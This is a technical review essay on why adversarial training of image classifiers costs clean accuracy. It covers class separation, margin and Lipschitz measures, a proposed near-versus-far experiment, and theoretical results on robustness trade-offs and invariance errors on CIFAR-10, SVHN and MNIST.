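The distance between class centers doesn't account for how spread out each class is. Suppose two classes have centers 10 units apart and a standard deviation of 5 along the line between them. If both are normally distributed, about 16% of each class lies past the midpoint. With centers 4 units apart and a standard deviation of 0.5, almost none does. The measure also treats every cat as equally close to dogs, including the few that look like dogs.

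Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, found no standard way to measure the separation of classes in a real dataset. One measure they describe is the optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn the examples of one class into those of the other. It takes into account how the examples are spread out, but still gives a single number for each pair of classes.

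### Margin

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define an image's margin as the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer $\hat y$:

$$m(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the distance negative for images that the network already gets wrong, so that right and wrong answers fall on one scale.

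Computing the exact margin of a deep network is intractable. An attack that changes the answer gives an upper limit, since a smaller change might also have worked. Ngnawé and colleagues estimate margins with the FAB attack, which looks for the smallest successful change without a fixed budget. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

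Running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image is safer than relying on one attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this with 102 implementations of 20 attacks. No single attack always found the smallest change, and the quality of the code mattered a great deal. On a scale where 100% means matching the best result from any attack, one attack scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in a popular software library. The library's version restarted the attack five times instead of once and used up its allowance of queries before trying smaller changes.

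For most of the robust networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, the logit gap ranked images in much the same order as the margin, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. Two networks were clear exceptions, so using the logit gap in place of the margin needs checking for each network. In an ordinary network with zero robust accuracy, every image is close to the boundary, and differences in margin may mean little.

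Wang and colleagues changed the size of the training perturbation on boundary examples alone, which affected clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness. This suggests that the treatment of boundary examples matters for the accuracy cost. It doesn't show that closeness to another class matters, because boundary examples need not be close to another class.

### Steepness, and why the scale of the scores matters

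The hypothesis also needs a measure of how fast a network's scores change around an image. Yang and colleagues estimate the local Lipschitz constant, averaged over $n$ test images, as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

The ratio's numerator is the sum of the changes in all the class scores $f$, and its denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. A version of PGD that maximizes this ratio instead of the loss searches for the maximum in ten steps of ε/5. Because the search can miss the steepest direction, the estimate may be too low.

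On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the estimate was 426 for a normally trained network (93.8% clean accuracy), 95 for one trained with local linearization (91.4%), 26 for an adversarially trained one (83.5%) and 13 for one trained with TRADES at β = 6 (84.5%). The ordering mostly fits the hypothesis, but the TRADES network was twice as smooth as the adversarially trained one and slightly more accurate. A network trained with a penalty on its input gradient had an estimate of 29 and a clean accuracy of only 80.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

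These raw numbers also depend on the size of the scores. Multiplying every score by 0.1 leaves the network's answers unchanged but reduces the estimate tenfold. *LiST* (2026) describes the same relationship for temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a network's confidence after training, which divides the scores by a number $T$ and therefore divides the Lipschitz constant by $T$ too. According to *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), earlier experiments found that adversarial training makes the scores smaller. Some of the drop from 426 to 26 may therefore reflect smaller scores rather than a flatter shape.

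One way to remove the scale is to divide the logit gap $g(x)$ by the greatest rate $L(x)$ at which that gap changes nearby:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{g(x)}{L(x)}$$

Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the gap and the rate equally, so their ratio ρ stays the same. Suppose a normally trained network has a gap of 6 and a rate of 120 around some image, and an adversarially trained one has a gap of 2 and a rate of 20. The rate has fallen sixfold, but ρ has only doubled, from 0.05 to 0.10. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses a similar ratio and shows that it is a lower bound on the margin when $L$ is the true Lipschitz constant. This guarantee does not hold when $L$ is an estimate that may be too low.

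Dividing each logit gap by the network's median gap helps show whether images near another class lose more than their share. If the median gap falls from 6 to 3 and a near image's gap falls from 2 to 1, both have halved, so the image has lost nothing extra. If the image's gap instead falls to 0.5, it has shrunk proportionally more than the median, as the hypothesis predicts.

### A test that compares near and far examples

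A fair test needs pairs of networks with the same architecture, starting weights, image order and training schedule, so that the only difference is whether training alters the inputs. Before training them, the experimenter sorts the test images with a separate measure, such as $d_h$ from a third network, and fixes a near group and a far group. These could be the closest and farthest fifths. The main result is then the extra fall in accuracy in the near group:

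$$E(\varepsilon) = \big[A_{\text{near}}(0)-A_{\text{near}}(\varepsilon)\big] - \big[A_{\text{far}}(0)-A_{\text{far}}(\varepsilon)\big]$$

Here $A(\varepsilon)$ is clean accuracy after training with budget ε, and $A(0)$ is clean accuracy after normal training. If the hypothesis is correct, $E$ should be positive and generally grow with ε. If $E$ is positive even when 2ε is smaller than the pixel distance from any near image to another class, overlapping perturbation ranges are probably not the cause.

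The groups have to come from a separate measure to avoid a selection effect. If the experimenter instead picked images that the normally trained network classified correctly by a tiny margin, almost any other network, including a second normally trained one, would misclassify many of them. The near group would then lose accuracy even if adversarial training did nothing. A useful check is to calculate $E$ for two normally trained networks with different random seeds, where $E$ should be close to zero.

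Since both networks in a pair classify the same images, the experimenter can count the images lost (right before, wrong after) and gained (wrong before, right after). A net loss of 200 images could be 200 lost and none gained, or 260 lost and 60 gained. The second pattern would suggest that adversarial training made some images harder to classify and also changed what the network relies on.

The experiment also needs several seeds. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022), a study of random noise, used 20 runs on CIFAR-10 and reported 95% confidence intervals. Extra seeds show how much the result varies between training runs, but they don't add test images, so testing five seeds on the same 1,000 images is not equivalent to testing on 5,000 images.

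A positive $E$ would not show that flattening was the cause. Adding a third network to each pair, smoothed by a method such as curvature regularization but never trained on adversarial images, would help test this. If flattening is responsible, this network should misclassify many of the same near images as the adversarially trained one.

### Percentage points and odds

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 near images and 1,000 far ones. The odds of an error are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones.

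| Group | Correct, normal training | Correct, adversarial training | Fall (points) | Odds of error, normal | Odds of error, adversarial | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 900 | 700 | 20 | 0.111 | 0.429 | 3.9 |
| Far | 980 | 940 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 3.1 |

The near group's accuracy loss in percentage points was five times the other group's, and $E$ is 16 points. The two losses look much more similar when measured in odds.

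Measuring the effect in percentage points shows where the classifier loses accuracy. Of the 240 additional errors, 200 are on near images, which matters to anyone using the classifier. But this measure cannot show that closeness made adversarial training more harmful, because the near group was harder from the start and probably had more images with small logit gaps. If adversarial training had multiplied the odds of an error by 3.1 in both groups, the near group would still have lost 15.8 points. This equal increase in odds would account for about 12 of the 16 points in $E$.

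Comparing odds adjusts for this difference in starting difficulty, but it assumes that a uniform effect multiplies the odds equally in every group, which may not be true of real networks. Odds also depend heavily on small counts, such as the 20 errors in the far group before adversarial training. The near group's factor is 1.23 times the far group's, but treating the before and after counts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.2. These data are therefore compatible with no extra effect on near images, or with a factor twice as large as the far group's.

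The two measures agree on which group loses more if both groups start with the same accuracy, because a larger fall in percentage points then always means a larger rise in the odds of error. To make the starting accuracies similar, an experimenter can train several more ordinary networks, record how often they classify each image correctly, and match each near image with a far image of similar difficulty. These networks should be separate from those in the main comparison, because reusing the same ones would reintroduce the selection effect.

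### Other reasons for a larger fall near another class

Mislabeled images tend to end up in the near group. A photograph of a cat labeled "dog" will usually be close to other photographs of cats, which count as another class. Yang and colleagues found an image in SVHN that appears twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5, and three images in a subset of ImageNet that appear as both cat and dog. Such errors can make adversarial training look worse than it is. According to Xiong and colleagues, adversarial training makes networks less likely to memorize wrong labels. If a test image and its near-copy in the training set share a wrong label, the ordinary network may repeat that label and count as correct, while the adversarially trained network gives the true class and counts as wrong.

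Some test images are too easy because the training set contains copies of them. Barz and Denzler found duplicates or near-duplicates for 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 ones. On CIFAR-10, one ordinary network had an error rate of 0% on the images with copies and 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 2.9% and 26.1%. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) uses a broader definition and counts about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 8%. Duplicates can also distort comparisons between classes. Barz and Denzler found 59 in the frog class but only 11 in the cat class, so a difference in accuracy between the two could be partly due to the copies. Barz and Denzler have published versions of both test sets with the duplicates replaced.

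Overfitting late in training can also distort the comparison, so both networks in a pair should use the same rule for choosing when to stop, based on images outside the test set. Calculating $E$ on the training images is also useful. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, while the normally trained one reached 100% and 93.8%. The adversarially trained network therefore misclassified only about 80 of the 50,000 training images. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on how steep the scores can be, which would cause errors on training images too. In that network, at least, most of the accuracy cost came from poorer generalization to new images.

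Weak attacks can cause a different error by making a network seem robust with little loss of clean accuracy. When the network's scores are very large, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified image can round to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that PGD can fail badly for this reason, while FAB, which uses differences between scores, is unaffected. A network with inflated scores could therefore appear to disprove the hypothesis even though it is not robust.

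### Why a combined score hides the effect

Researchers sometimes summarize a network by averaging its clean and robust accuracy. Suppose that in the invented example, robust accuracy rises from 0% to 35% in the near group and from 0% to 65% in the far group. The near group's average then rises from 45% to 52.5%, and the far group's from 49% to 79.5%. Both groups seem to have improved, but the averages don't show that the near group lost 20 points of clean accuracy.

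Robust accuracy alone has a similar problem, since robust error includes natural error. For random noise, Siedel and colleagues separate the two by subtracting clean accuracy from robust accuracy and dividing the difference by clean accuracy. This isolates robustness, but a network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% gets the same score (−0.5) as one whose accuracy falls from 70% to 35%. The area under a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget is no better for this purpose, and Cinà and colleagues warn against comparing these areas between networks with different clean accuracy.

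Results at a single perturbation budget can also be misleading. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training had the lowest robust error at a budget of 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%). A useful report of the near-versus-far test would therefore give clean accuracy for each group at every training budget, and robust accuracy at each of several attack budgets.

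## Are real classes too close for a classifier to be both robust and accurate?

In the common image datasets, an attacker with the usual perturbation budget can't make images of different classes coincide, except for a few that are mislabeled or noisy. A classifier that is both robust and accurate on the remaining images therefore exists, so overlap between classes doesn't explain why trained networks lose accuracy on them. Such a classifier may not exist for new images, because it is possible to construct a problem in which every sample looks well separated and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is still unavoidable.

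### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument for an unavoidable trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their artificial problem, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

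With $p = 0.95$, the feature $x_1$ gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is almost useless alone, because its mean is tiny compared with its standard deviation of 1. But if $d$ is 10,000 and η is 0.03, their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η (0.06 here) can move the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes them look exactly like the weak features of the other class. A change of that size is far too small to change the sign of $x_1$.

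Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof compares what a classifier does when $x_1$ and the weak features point to the same class with what it does when they point to different ones. Let $B$ be how often it sides with $x_1$ when they disagree, and $A$ how often it contradicts both when they agree. Without an attack, the weak features follow the distribution of the true class, so

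$$\text{clean error} = pA + (1-p)B$$

Under the attack they follow the distribution of the wrong class. The classifier is then right only if it sides with a correct $x_1$ or contradicts both kinds of evidence:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le pB + (1-p)A$$

Following $x_1$ when the features disagree protects the classifier from the attack but also causes errors on unaltered inputs. Since $p$ is at least one half, multiplying the clean error by $p/(1-p)$ gives at least $pB + (1-p)A$, which proves the bound. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ gets 95% clean and robust accuracy.

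Adversarial training also finds this classifier, at least for the linear model that Tsipras and colleagues analyze. It gives the weak features zero weight, and clean accuracy falls from over 99% to 95%. All the errors are on inputs whose $x_1$ has the wrong sign, which resemble the other class in the only feature that stays informative under attack. So adversarial training does reduce accuracy on examples that are in one sense close to another class. But the cause is more specific than a general limit on steepness. The classifier ignores the weak features, which could have distinguished these examples from the other class.

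Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solve a similar problem exactly. Their two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the best robust classifier gives feature $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\;0)$$

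It ignores every feature whose mean is smaller than the budget, however many of them there are. The best ordinary classifier uses them all.

Real networks show a similar tension between robustness and accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 79.6%. When half of each training batch was unaltered images, clean accuracy recovered to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. These results could reflect an unavoidable trade-off or a training method that handles both goals badly.

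### Models that are too simple

People seem to recognize images both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a suitable classifier exists. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, starts from this observation and proposes that the models are too simple to be both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues had already responded to the point about people, saying that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

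In Nakkiran's main example, each of $n$ features equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. With 100,000 features, their sum averages $2{,}000y$ with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost never wrong. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. No linear classifier can make its robust error arbitrarily small here. For linear classifiers that simply add up some subset of the features, Nakkiran proves that

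$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive constant γ, so the more accurate such a classifier is, the closer its robust error must be to 100%.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the problem in Nakkiran's example. Every original feature is +1 or −1, so the classifier can undo the attack by rounding each altered feature to the nearer of the two, then sum the features as before. Rounding would not help in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, where the features vary continuously and the noise hides the shift. A weak feature with an altered value of 0.40 could have started at 0.34 or 0.46. That attack destroys information that no classifier can recover, while the attack in Nakkiran's example leaves the information intact but in a form that linear classifiers can't use. The dispute about real images is largely about which example they resemble.

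Robustness can also require far more computation than rounding. In another of Nakkiran's examples, the label is a function of $n$ bits that takes exponential time to compute, and one extra feature, equal to 0 or ε, reveals the label. An ordinary classifier only has to read that feature, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but one that is hard for networks of a given size to compute would have the same effect.

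Even when a robust solution exists, training may not find it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes synthetic data in which the classes form five alternating bands along some features and seven along others. When the allowed perturbation was below a certain size, adversarially trained networks used only the simpler, five-band features. Above that size, full robustness required both kinds of feature, and adversarial training produced networks whose clean and robust accuracy were both 50%, no better than guessing.

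*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that, on real images, more complex models were more robust to most of the attacks tested, but not to one that uses only the model's scores. This mostly fits Nakkiran's explanation, but it is evidence about robustness, not about the clean accuracy that robust models lose.

### How far apart the images are

Yang and colleagues tested the overlap explanation by measuring the distances between images of different classes. They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. An attacker with a budget below $r$ cannot turn two such examples into the same input. The table gives the smallest distance between training images of different classes, measured as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of that distance is the smallest budget at which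 an attacker could make two of these images identical.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Budget at which ranges touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure excludes three bad examples out of 73,257. The figure for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, excludes the mislabeled duplicates mentioned earlier and two noisy images. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger in all four datasets. SVHN has the least room between classes, and its ranges start to touch at almost exactly 12/255, the budget that the curvature experiments described earlier used on this dataset.

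Yang and colleagues then prove that $r$-separated classes always allow a robust and accurate classifier. Let $\mathcal{X}_i$ be the set of all possible inputs of class $i$. The classifier gives each class a score proportional to the distance from the input to that class, and picks the class with the lowest score:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\min_{z\in\mathcal{X}_i}\|x-z\|, \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f_i(x)$$

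An unaltered input $x$ of class $y$ has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class, so the classifier labels it correctly. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ to $x'$, at most $r$ away. Since $x$ belongs to class $y$, $x'$ is at most $r$ from that class, and its score for $y$ is at most 1. Every input of another class is at least $2r$ from $x$ and therefore at least $r$ from $x'$, so the score of $x'$ for every other class is at least 1. The correct class still has the lowest score, except for a possible tie when the attacker moves the input by the full $r$.

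This classifier is also smooth. Moving an input changes its distance to a class by at most the distance moved, so each score changes at a rate of at most $1/r$, and the difference between two scores at a rate of at most $2/r$. By the formula from the discussion of steepness, two inputs $2r$ apart with logit gaps of 2 require a slope of at least $2\times 2/(2r) = 2/r$. The distance classifier is therefore as flat as its gaps allow and still makes no errors, so flatness does not have to reduce accuracy on separated data.

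Separation requires every pair to be far apart, but the lowest possible robust error can be estimated even when a few pairs are close. If an attacker can turn a cat and a horse into the same altered image, any classifier gets at most one of the two right. If there are $k$ images of each class and at most $m$ cats can be matched with $m$ different horses in this way, the lowest possible robust error on those images is $m/(2k)$. This follows from a theorem that Bhagoji and colleagues prove with optimal transport. They applied it to 2,000 cat and 2,000 horse images from CIFAR-10, and the lowest possible error stayed at zero up to a pixel budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual one. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives further bounds that depend on the geometry of the classes and hold for every classifier.

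With more than two classes, images of several classes can coincide at once, which makes the calculation much harder. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to this case and applies it to CIFAR-10, with budgets measured as straight-line lengths. At budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, the lowest possible error was zero, while the best models with proven robustness had errors of 60% and 80%. In a simpler problem with only planes, birds and ships, TRADES could not get the robust error on its training images much below 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, at a budget where almost no error was necessary.

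### Why trained networks still lose accuracy

If a good classifier exists for these images, training fails to find it. Yang and colleagues compared normal training with several robust methods, using the steepness estimate described earlier. The smoothest networks came from adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training, which trains on each original image and its altered copy together. TRADES with its largest weight, β = 6, produced the smoothest network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

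The most robust networks generalized badly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 93.5% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images, and TRADES at β = 6 reached 91.2% and 48.6%. The gap in clean accuracy between training and test images was almost as large with TRADES as the one described earlier for adversarial training. The networks were accurate and mostly robust on the training images, which the separation theorem shows is possible, but much less so on new images. Limited training data may be part of the reason.

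The failure on MNIST was different. With a small network, raising β from 1 to 6 reduced steepness from 9.7 to 2.9 and clean test accuracy from 99.3% to 97.5%. Accuracy on the training images also fell, from 99.8% to 97.5%, so the problem was not generalization. A larger network had a steepness of only 1.4 at β = 6 and still classified 99.6% of test images correctly, slightly more than with normal training. These are single runs, but they are consistent with Nakkiran's explanation, under which smoothing should reduce accuracy in a network with little capacity but not in a larger one.

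On Restricted ImageNet, smoothness and accuracy are only loosely related. Local linearization made the network almost seven times less steep than normal training did and left clean accuracy at about 93.4%. Adversarial training reduced steepness more than a hundredfold, with 90.3% clean accuracy. A penalty on the input gradient gave a network three times as steep as the adversarially trained one, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 88.5%. Evidently a network can be made a fair amount smoother without losing accuracy, and accuracy depends on the smoothing method as well as the amount.

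Yang and colleagues also added dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step and often improves generalization. They used a share of half on SVHN and a fifth on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the results, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD.

| Dataset and method | Clean, without → with dropout | Robust, without → with dropout | Steepness, without → with dropout |
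|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, normal | 95.9% → 96.7% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 150 → 152 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.7% → 93.1% | 54.2% → 57.9% | 17 → 12 |
| SVHN, robust self-training | 92.4% → 95.2% | 51.4% → 55.2% | 23 → 18 |
| SVHN, TRADES (β = 3) | 91.9% → 94.1% | 54.4% → 62.4% | 10 → 5 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 93.8% → 93.9% | 0% → 0% | 426 → 384 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5% → 85.2% | 43.5% → 43.1% | 26 → 32 |
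| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 83.9% → 85.5% | 41.8% → 40.2% | 24 → 34 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 6) | 84.5% → 84.7% | 48.6% → 52.3% | 13 → 8 |

On SVHN, dropout reduced the accuracy lost to robust self-training from 3.5 points to 1.5, and the networks became smoother, more robust and more accurate. On CIFAR-10, most of the accuracy gap remained. Adversarial training and robust self-training gained about 1.6 points of clean accuracy, but the networks became steeper and slightly less robust, as the flattening hypothesis predicts. TRADES networks instead became smoother and much more robust, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

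### How far the best robust boundary moves

The separation theorem applies to classes with a gap between them. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study two classes with no such gap and allow the classifier to divide the inputs in any way. They compare the Bayes classifier, which minimizes clean error by picking the more likely class at every point, with the optimal robust classifier, which minimizes error under an attack with budget ε.

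Let $A_0$ and $A_\varepsilon$ be the regions in which the Bayes and robust classifiers choose class 1. Within any bounded part of the input space, the theorem limits how far a point in either region can be from the other region:

$$d(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} \quad\text{in general}, \qquad d(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le C_1\,\varepsilon \quad\text{if the Bayes boundary is smooth}$$

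The general case allows corners in the Bayes boundary but not infinitely sharp spikes. Both cases require the probability density of the inputs to be positive everywhere. Near the boundary, the density of each class must not change abruptly, and the difference between the two densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. An empty gap between classes violates the requirement of positive density. It also leaves no unique Bayes boundary to measure distance from, because every boundary inside the gap is equally accurate.

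Under these assumptions, a small shift of the boundary should cost very little clean accuracy. The two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so giving the wrong answer there adds few errors. If the difference between the densities grows at a rate of at most $K$, a shift of $s$ adds at most

$$\int_0^s K t\,dt = \frac{K s^2}{2}$$

to the clean error per unit of boundary area. A shift of order ε therefore costs on the order of ε², and a shift of order √ε costs on the order of ε.

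This is encouraging for small budgets, but it doesn't give the accuracy of a trained network. The theorem describes the exact minimizer among all possible classifiers, while a network can represent only some of them and training may not find the best one. The constants also matter, because in the smooth case $C_1$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and a boundary in that many dimensions can have a very large area.

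Morris and colleagues prove a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. For a boundary with corners, that number is roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{3d/2}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $d = 3{,}072$ input values and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.031$, this is about $10^{6950}$ images.

The theorem is also consistent with the bound of Tsipras and colleagues, because the theorem holds the classification problem fixed and lets the perturbation budget shrink, while the bound uses a budget large enough to reverse the weak features. Morris and colleagues describe the bound as a result about linear classifiers, but it holds for every classifier.

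### What a separated sample leaves open

Yang and colleagues conclude from the measured distances and the theorem that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns all possible inputs, while they measured only a finite set of images. They reply that test images were also far from training images of other classes, so close pairs must be rare.

Separation at this budget mostly shows that the dataset contains no near-copies with conflicting labels. In the random-label experiment described earlier, the smallest distances between CIFAR-10 images with different labels (0.098 from test to training images and 0.125 within the training set) were still well above 2ε, which is 0.062. By the same theorem, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for those randomly labeled images, even though no classifier could predict the random labels of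 new images.

The problem of Tsipras and colleagues passes the same test. With 10,000 weak features and a sample of 50,000 inputs from each class, every pair of inputs from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by at least 4 in at least one feature. Their perturbation ranges would overlap only if they were within 0.12 of each other, so the sample would be separated by more than 30 times the necessary distance. A classifier could be accurate and robust on all 100,000 inputs, but the bound would still apply to new ones.

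Yang and colleagues reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the trade-off requires an attack budget of at least 2η, and that real budgets are far smaller than the distance between real images of different classes. But η and the distance between classes are different quantities. In the artificial problem, η is 0.03, while half the smallest distance in the sample is more than 2. We therefore cannot tell from the distances between images whether networks rely on many weak features that a small attack can reverse.

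The strongest evidence that ordinary networks can represent a classifier that is both robust and accurate comes from Yang and colleagues. They trained a network with access to the CIFAR-10 test images, and it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network that classified 83.5% of test images correctly had the same architecture, so its errors weren't due to a lack of capacity to fit these particular images. This evidence has a similar limit, though, because fitting known images is much easier than finding a rule that also works on unknown ones.

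A robust classifier can be harder to learn than an ordinary one even when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies classes that a linear classifier can separate by a margin large enough for the attacker's budget. With $n$ training examples and $d$ features, ordinary error can fall in proportion to $1/n$. But for any learning method, there are problems of this kind in which robust error is at least proportional to $d/n$. The dependence on $d$ disappears if the classes are separated by clearly more than the budget requires. The result concerns robust error, so it explains poor robustness on new inputs more directly than lost clean accuracy.

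The measurements also cover only broad classes. Restricted ImageNet merges 118 of ImageNet's dog classes, most of them breeds, into a single "dog" class, so distances between similar terriers of different breeds were not measured. Splitting the class into breeds could reduce the smallest distance between classes but not increase it, because it would add pairs to the comparison. The reduction might be small, since photographs of similar dogs usually differ in pose, lighting and background, but the figure of 0.180 does not apply to a task that requires telling breeds apart.

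## Can a robust model ignore changes that alter the true class?

A robust model can ignore changes that alter the true class. On handwritten digits, a limited change can make most people read a 3 as a 5, while a robust network still classifies it as a 3. Adversarial training encourages this error because it gives every altered image the label of the original. The evidence is strongest for MNIST, where the allowed changes are large, but similar class changes seem to occur within the limit usually used for color images. It is less clear how much this error lowers accuracy on unaltered images, since MNIST networks that make it still classify about 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

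### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways in which a classifier $f$ can fail on an altered image. They assume an oracle $\mathcal{O}$, in practice a group of people, that gives each image its true class or rejects it as unrecognizable. If $f$ classifies $x$ correctly and $x^*$ is an altered copy within the budget, the two errors are

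$$\text{sensitivity error: } f(x^*) \neq f(x) \qquad\quad \text{invariance error: } f(x^*) = f(x) \text{ but } \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$$

A sensitivity error is the familiar adversarial example, in which the network changes its answer although the true class is assumed to stay the same. In an invariance error, the true class changes but the network's answer doesn't. An invariance error also requires that the changed input $x^*$ still show a recognizable class.

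The idea of an invariance-based adversarial example comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which reports that the class content of almost any image can be changed without changing a network's activations. A network makes an invariance error when it keeps its original answer even though the true class has changed. Robust accuracy usually counts this as a success, because the answer is scored against the original label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe the extreme case of a constant classifier, which gives every image the same label. Its answer never changes, so it makes no sensitivity errors, but it makes an invariance error whenever a change turns an image it had right into another class.

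### Why no single budget avoids both

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into a recognizable image of another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta) \text{ is a class other than } \mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

Tramèr and colleagues replace the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple. The change has an $\ell_2$ length of 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible. So some image $x_2$ of another class lies at distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$ from the original image $x$, and some noisy image $x_1$ lies farther away but still shows a goldfinch. Training with a budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ does not require the right answer at $x_1$, so the network may make a sensitivity error there. If the budget is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it includes $x_2$, and a network that is robust within it makes an invariance error at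 $x_2$.

The problem would disappear with a distance that agreed with human judgment, so that every image of the same class as $x$ was closer to $x$ than any image of another class. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With that distance, a classifier could label every new image correctly by storing one example of each class and choosing the nearest.

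The argument is about what robustness within a fixed budget can guarantee. It doesn't rule out a classifier that avoids both errors, since a network trained with a small budget might still classify $x_1$ correctly.

### Digits that change class

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often a digit's class can be changed within the perturbation budgets used on MNIST. For each test digit, their algorithm took training digits of other classes and rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 of the image's 28 pixels, and sheared and resized them, which should not change their class. It then chose the variant closest to the test digit and moved the test digit's pixels toward it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the budget.

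Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a new class, regardless of any network's output. Of the 100 unaltered control digits, all the labelers agreed on 98, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

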